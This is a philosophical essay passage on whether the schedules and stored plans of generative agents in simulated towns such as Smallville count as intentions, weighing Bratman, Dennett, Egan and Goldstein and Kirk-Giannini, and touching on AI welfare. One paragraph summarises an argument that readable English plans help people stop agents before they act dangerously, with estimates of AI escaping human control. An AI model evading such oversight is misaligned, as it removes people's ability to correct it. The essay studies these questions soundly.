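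The numbers are too rough to support a strong conclusion. Some traits have only two possible values, such as being a US citizen or not, so their correlation can only be 1 or −1. Oddly, the smaller Llama model also followed greatly altered beliefs better than slightly altered ones. Finally, the beliefs were about how groups of people behave, and a character may follow an instruction like "send $8 this time" more readily than the idea that older people are more trusting.

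Mannekote and colleagues also asked models to forecast how much a character would send in later rounds to a partner who always returned the same amount. For most combinations of model and partner, the error grew as the forecast went from one round ahead to six. If a model predicts its character's choices poorly six rounds ahead in such a simple game, what a character says it will do next week is probably a poor guide to what it will do, unless the software stores that statement and acts on it.

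Other studies find similar gaps for preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used 24 descriptions of what an agent should value and found that the preferences agents revealed in direct tests did not consistently explain how they played strategic games. *Bias Cascade* (2026) points to one possible cause. A model may describe how often people choose something without choosing it that often itself. It might correctly state that a third of shopkeepers close early on Fridays, then simulate every shopkeeper staying open until six.

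### From tasks to towns

Researchers can tell whether a plan helped with a coding or household task because they can check whether the agent succeeded, for example by fixing a bug. There is no similar test of whether Klaus should spend Tuesday evening at the library or the cafe, so the finding that agents succeed less often without a plan doesn't apply directly to him.

The task also limits what an agent can sensibly do. A coding agent has to patch a bug before it can validate the patch, whatever its plan, which is one reason agents with and without a plan take similar steps. A simulated character has more freedom. If its plan puts a trip to the park before lunch instead of after, no failing test will make it return to the usual order. Advisory plans could therefore influence a character's free time more than a coding agent's work. They could also influence it less, if the character's description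 creates habits as strong as those the coding models learned in training, and the task experiments can't settle which is true.

Departures from a plan also mean something different in daily life, where they can make the simulated day more realistic. In *GATSim*, the simulation of city travel, agents sometimes forget to end their plans with the journey home, but according to the paper they usually correct the omission before the day is over. A compliance score would count that trip home as an unplanned step.

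The score could still be useful in a town, to measure how closely a character follows their morning plan. Suppose Eddy plans to go to class, compose, have dinner and do his schoolwork, but after dinner he accepts an invitation to the pub. He has done three of his four planned activities, in order, and added an unplanned one. His coverage and order are each 3/4, his fidelity is 4/5, and his compliance is (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 0.77.

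The main reason not to apply the results for advisory plans to Smallville as a whole is that its schedules are enforced. A coding model can overlook its plan at step 30, but Eddy's schedule entry for 9 p.m. doesn't lose its effect as the day goes on. The risk that a model will overlook advisory text matters mainly in his conversations and reactions.

Other simulated towns fall in between. In *GenWorld* (2026), an urban simulation, the program uses schedules to determine which agents are active at each step, then gives each active agent a limited set of options, from which the model may make the choice. In CityReal, the simulation by Bougie and colleagues, a separate component decides whether an agent should continue, revise or replace its current intention. An experimenter who changed the text of that intention would also need to record this component's decisions. Otherwise, the experimenter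 couldn't tell whether an agent had kept the new intention without acting on it or the component had soon replaced it.

The method of changing a text and checking the result is easier to apply to simulated towns than the findings are. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a version of it for models that fill in a checklist or scoring guide before making a decision. The researchers chose tasks in which the completed checklist fully determines the correct decision, so each edit has one predictable consequence. Editing a schedule entry that names a place and a time has a nearly as predictable consequence. If someone changes Klaus's 6 p.m. entry from the library to the cafe, he should be at the cafe at six if he follows the schedule, and checking this doesn't require judging whether the cafe was the better choice.

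## Whether a plan that causes action is an intention

If Klaus goes to the cafe because someone rewrote his schedule, then the schedule controls where he goes. Whether he also intended to go there depends partly on how the software works and partly on what an intention is, which philosophers dispute even for people.

### The argument from stored sentences

The most detailed argument for crediting Smallville's characters with attitudes is the one Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give in *AI Wellbeing*. Their conclusion is about beliefs and desires, and they try to reach it from several rival theories. One of these is *representationalism*, which holds that a belief or desire is an internal state that stands for something and has the right effects on behavior. Probably most philosophers of mind accept some version of it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use the version of the philosopher Jerry Fodor,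 and their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent has beliefs and desires if it has internal states whose meanings the world can match or fail to match, if those states have causal powers, and if the generalizations of everyday psychology are largely true of them. One such generalization is that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.
2. The records in a memory stream are English sentences, so they have meanings of this kind.
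3. Whether a sentence is in the memory stream directly affects what the character does.
4. We can reason about what a character will do from its stored beliefs and desires, as we do with people.
5. The characters therefore have beliefs and desires.

They accept that the conclusion may not hold on every theory. *Psychofunctionalism* defines belief by its role in the scientific account of human thinking, and software built so differently from a brain may have nothing in that role.

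Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't argue separately that plans are intentions, but *A Case for AI Consciousness* shows how they could. It classifies stored sentences by how the software uses them. The sentence "Eddy takes a short walk at 4:05" could be a memory, a prediction or a plan. It would count as a plan because the program reads it to choose what Eddy does next.

A presence effect is enough to give a plan causal powers. For example, a plan would have them if it made an agent livelier, whatever the plan said. But the argument also requires a content effect, because everyday psychology predicts that someone who plans to go to the park will tend to go there. Of the two imaginary pharmacists, only the one whose plans govern his actions would clearly meet that requirement.

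Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that a language agent's architecture enforces the roles of its beliefs and desires. This is nearly right for Smallville's schedules, but much less convincing for beliefs and desires. The program can put the sentence that Klaus is passionate about research into a prompt, but it can't make the model act on it. In the trust game that Mannekote and colleagues studied, characters mostly failed to act on altered beliefs in their prompts. The argument may therefore work better for plans, which the paper mentions only in passing, than for the beliefs and desires it is meant to establish.

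In a later paper, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply a stricter test to language models themselves. They discuss a model that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the model might not have been using that information, so they edited the internal activity as if a square had changed, and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The equivalent in Smallville would be to edit a stored sentence and see what the character did. The code makes the result fairly predictable for a schedule entry, but someone would have to run the experiment for a belief.

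*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* doesn't need agents to have genuine attitudes, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge in footnotes, because its main argument is about safety. If an agent keeps its plans in English, people can read them and stop it before it does something dangerous. In two illustrative calculations, this and other advantages of language agents reduce the chance that advanced AI escapes human control with catastrophic results from about 10% to 0.05% in one and 1.9% in the other. The argument requires agents to do what their plans say, though it doesn't require Eddy to intend anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that a model's biases might lead it to write plans that don't serve the agent's goal, but their replies concern how well the model reasons, not whether the agent then follows the plan.

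### Bratman's conditions

The standard account of how intentions differ from desires comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work. Someone who wants both to go to a concert and to stay home has to weigh one desire against the other. Once she intends to go, she treats the matter as settled. She then has to work out how to get there, and she can't accept a dinner invitation for the same evening without giving up the concert.

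Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, list the features of intention that the philosopher Williams takes from accounts like Bratman's. On these accounts, intentions serve to make the world fit their content, involve commitment and form part of larger plans. They can also concern the distant future and leave details open. Williams looked for intentions in the internal activity of language models and found states with some of these features. Smallville's plans are easier to examine because they are in plain English.

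Eddy's schedule *settles conduct*, because at 4:05 the program doesn't compare the walk with another snack. When the same plan is only advisory text in a prompt, it doesn't settle conduct and works more like a desire than an intention.

Bratman's distinction also fits the four characters who expressed interest in Isabella's party but didn't plan to come. If they had any attitude to the party, it was a desire without an intention.

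The schedule's *resistance to reconsideration* is harder to assess, since the schedule persists mainly because the program seldom prompts the agent to reconsider it. It could still be an intention, because people also keep most of their intentions out of habit.

When the program prompts the model to decide whether a character should react, the prompt may not include the character's plan. If John's plan to make dinner is missing, it can't make him less likely to stop and talk to Eddy. An intention should have that effect, since it ought to take more to interrupt a settled plan than to fill a free hour. An experimenter could test for it by giving John a plan for dinner in some runs and a free hour in others, and counting how often he stops. Agents in *GATSim* would be more likely to pass this test, because the day's plan is retrieved before they react.

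A person can also stick to an intention for too long. Park and colleagues report that characters occasionally entered shops after closing time, and they attribute this to the characters not knowing the hours. A person who doesn't know that a shop shuts at five will also set out for it at six, so these visits needn't mean that a schedule runs regardless of the facts. The case for calling a schedule an intention would be weaker if a character had a record of the closing time and its schedule sent it there anyway. Bratman thinks that a person's intentions should be consistent with her beliefs, but Smallville has no general check of a schedule against records that the planning prompt left out.

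Bratman's remaining condition is that an intention *constrains further planning*. Plans in Smallville meet this condition well within a single day. Eddy's plan to compose in the afternoon limits what the more detailed entries for those hours can contain. People often plan in much the same way, deciding to take a trip first and choosing the train later.

A plan in these simulations doesn't always rule out new opportunities that conflict with it, as an intention would. Someone who intends to do homework this evening won't treat going to the pub as an option until she reconsiders the homework. But if Maria invites Eddy to the pub, the model can accept for him without ever receiving his plan to do homework. Plans made for another day constrain the character even less. If a character promises on the 13th to attend a party on the 14th, the party will be in the new schedule only if the program retrieves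 the promise and the model uses it.

On Bratman's account, a Smallville schedule matches an intention about the next few minutes fairly well, but matches one about tomorrow poorly. Another difficulty is that his conditions are partly standards of rationality. A person who accepts two invitations for the same hour has made a mistake by her own standards. If Eddy's software does the same, a programmer might call it a bug, but it isn't obvious that Eddy has any standards by which it would be a mistake.

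### Patterns of behavior

Daniel Dennett and other *interpretationists* would start with an agent's behavior rather than its memory stream. They hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that others can predict and explain well by treating one as a rational agent. On this view, even Alice, the desire-driven agent with no day plan, could have intentions. A plan that a character's software stored but never used would not count toward the character having intentions.

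Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that Smallville's characters pass this test too. They say it would be hard to explain why Isabella had so many conversations about a party unless she had the goal of holding one. That seems right, but they overstate the behavior. They write that she met and invited every resident, but her invitation reached only half of them. In the paper on catastrophic risk, they write that everyone in town was discussing Sam's chances in the election by the end of the day, but even after two days only about a third of the town knew that he was running. These slips matter more for interpretationism than for representationalism, because an interpretationist has only the behavior as evidence.

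In a published reply, *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (2025), Bradley makes both points. He argues that a careful look at how language agents behave and are built casts doubt on whether they have the mental states that matter for wellbeing. He thinks the debate should draw much more on what philosophers and cognitive scientists have learned about belief and desire.

For Dennett, a system has beliefs only if treating it as a rational agent explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact, which rules out thermometers. The more strictly a program enforces a plan, the harder this condition is to meet, because there is less need to attribute an intention in order to predict the action. Anyone who can open Eddy's schedule can predict his walk to the minute without considering what he wants. Treating him as an agent is more useful for predicting what tomorrow's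 schedule will contain, or what he will do when his father stops to talk.

Eric Schwitzgebel also thinks of belief as a pattern of dispositions, but he includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. For him, a being with only part of the pattern is a borderline case. If Smallville's characters have no experiences, they are borderline believers at best, whatever their software stores. The same approach to intentions would make the characters who missed the party doubtful cases even if they were conscious, because they spoke as if they intended to go and then stayed away.

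Friedman and Duede reach a similar conclusion about method. They note that a person can *accept* something for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story during a trial. To tell acceptance from belief, one has to change the evidence and the practical stakes and see whether the person's attitude changes too. They doubt that inspecting a model's internal states can replace this test.

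Researchers could test plans in the same way. Suppose Klaus plans to go to the cafe, and in different runs a friend asks him to the park, a professor offers to read his paper, or the library catches fire. These runs could show what it would take to make him give up the plan, which is what distinguishes a commitment from a default. A successful swap shows only that the plan guided him on one evening.

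### Calling a text a plan

Zhao and colleagues take a more skeptical position. They borrow the philosopher Frances Egan's distinction between what a system computes and the *intentional gloss*, which is a theorist's description of the system's states as being about something. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the gloss is that the text expresses a young composer's wishes. Egan holds that the computation alone doesn't establish the gloss, which needs its own justification, usually from what the theorist is trying to explain.

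Smallville's records are in English, and the researchers named one kind "plans", so it is easy to overlook how the program uses them. But a programmer could store every entry as its opposite and have the software reverse it before acting. Eddy's 4:05 entry would then be an instruction not to take a walk, and he would take one. Anyone who read the entry without knowing about the reversal would misunderstand it. So even a supporter of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini has to look at how the program uses a sentence before deciding what it means for the character.

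A swap provides some of the justification Egan asks for. If Klaus goes to whichever place the entry lists, calling the entry his plan helps to explain where he goes. That is reason enough for a game designer to use the word, but not for someone who wants to know whether Klaus has a mind and whether it matters how he is treated, because a description can be useful without being literally true. Park and colleagues appear to use the word as a designer would, since they say their talk of agents doing things is shorthand.

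### The schedule as a script

Many people would object that an enforced schedule is a script, not an intention. The program looks up 4:05, finds that a walk is scheduled, and moves the character. An actor who follows a script and storms out on her stage husband doesn't intend to leave him. On this objection, better evidence that schedules control the characters weakens the case for calling those schedules intentions, because control is what we would expect from a script.

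The usual reply is that Eddy's own model wrote the schedule from records of his life and can change it when something happens, whereas a player piano doesn't punch its own paper roll. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because people also carry out many of their intentions without further thought. We wouldn't call a morning routine a script just because someone follows it half asleep.

However, this argument relies on a loose sense of "revision." A person who revises her plans compares the old plan with the new opportunity. In Smallville, the model can override the old plan without having it in the prompt, and so without comparing the two. This shows that the schedule isn't fixed, but it is closer to an interruption than to a change of mind.

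It is also unclear in what sense the model is Eddy's own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini face a related problem, because the theories they rely on seem to imply that fictional characters have beliefs. They imagine a novelist who gives each character a full set of beliefs and desires and works out, step by step, what such a person would do. To avoid attributing beliefs to these characters, they compare them to a marionette, which has no mind because every explanation of what it does includes the puppeteer's thoughts about what it does.

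The Smallville researchers weren't puppeteers in this sense. They gave Isabella the idea of a party, but they had no thoughts about her decorating the cafe the afternoon before. The language model is a more plausible puppeteer. It receives a third-person description of Eddy, continues a list of what he will do today, and does the same for 24 other characters, much as the novelist does. If the model has beliefs about what Eddy will do, the explanation of his actions depends on those beliefs, and by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's condition Eddy has no beliefs himself.

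They could answer that the model is part of Eddy, since they compare it to a cerebral cortex. But everyone in the town runs on the same model, whereas people don't share a cortex. The problem disappears if the model has no beliefs, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have any. They also suggest that each session with a model might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. In Smallville, that could mean that one agent writes Eddy's morning schedule and another decides whether he should stop for a chat, with only the stored records connecting them.

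When an experimenter rewrites Klaus's plan to send him to the cafe, the explanation for his going there includes the experimenter's thoughts about where he will go, so under the marionette condition he is a marionette for that evening. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, because the schedule has the same control over him on days when the model wrote it. But showing that a plan controls an action doesn't show that the plan is the agent's own.

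Goldstein and Levinstein raise related doubts about newer agents that write software. Users set these agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and a small change in the prompt can change what the agent does. A Smallville character does keep its memories from one day to the next. Its goals also come from outside, in the paragraph the researchers wrote, but people don't choose their upbringing either. Goldstein and Levinstein also note that coding agents often write a plan and then follow it, which they count as evidence of intentions. The results of Oota and colleagues give less support for intentions, because their models often departed from advisory plans the models themselves had written.

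### From intentions to welfare

Even if a schedule were an intention, it wouldn't follow that things could go well or badly for the character who had it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini base their argument for welfare mainly on desires. On one popular theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, so an agent with desires can have a good or bad life.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that a bare disposition to act may not be enough. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to do something from being genuinely attracted to it, and holds that only the attraction counts toward welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons from its basic goals to that action, and not when it acts from habit. By that standard, Eddy's afternoon of composing might count, since it comes from his wish to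 finish the piece. The stored routines that Yu and colleagues used for washing and brushing teeth would not count, although they control what a character does just as firmly.

Some critics dispute the step from desire to welfare. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit (2026) argues that welfare requires consciousness, or more exactly sentience, and that denying this has stranger implications than accepting it. His objection would stand even if Klaus had genuine intentions. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* is more cautious than either side, saying only that the technology for some key properties of such systems already exists.

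### What each view needs from the evidence

The interview study matters little to this debate. Eddy's schedule would have determined what he did even if the judges had shown no preference for answers written with access to plans. A unanimous preference for those answers wouldn't have shown that a plan resists reconsideration or that any agent has conscious experiences.

| View | What would make a stored plan an intention | Most useful evidence | Relevance of the interview study |
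|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | It has the causal role that everyday psychology gives to plans | The code, and swaps of the plan's content | Slight: plan text affected answers |
| Bratman's account | It settles conduct, resists reconsideration and constrains other plans | The code, interruptions and conflicting invitations | Almost none |
| Interpretationism (Dennett) | Nothing about the text; the agent's behavior has to fit the intention | Actions in many different situations | Some, since answers are behavior, but which records produced them is irrelevant |
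| Schwitzgebel's account | Nothing about the text; the agent needs the right dispositions, including conscious ones | Actions, plus a theory of consciousness | Some for behavior, none for experience |
| Egan's account | Calling it a plan helps to explain something | Swaps, judged against the purpose of the explanation | Slight |

Representationalists and followers of Bratman can rely on the code to show that a plan causes action only where the program enforces the plan. Where the plan is advisory, the code shows that its text reaches the model but not what the model does with it. Calling an advisory plan an intention therefore requires experiments that change the plan's text and check whether the agent's actions change.
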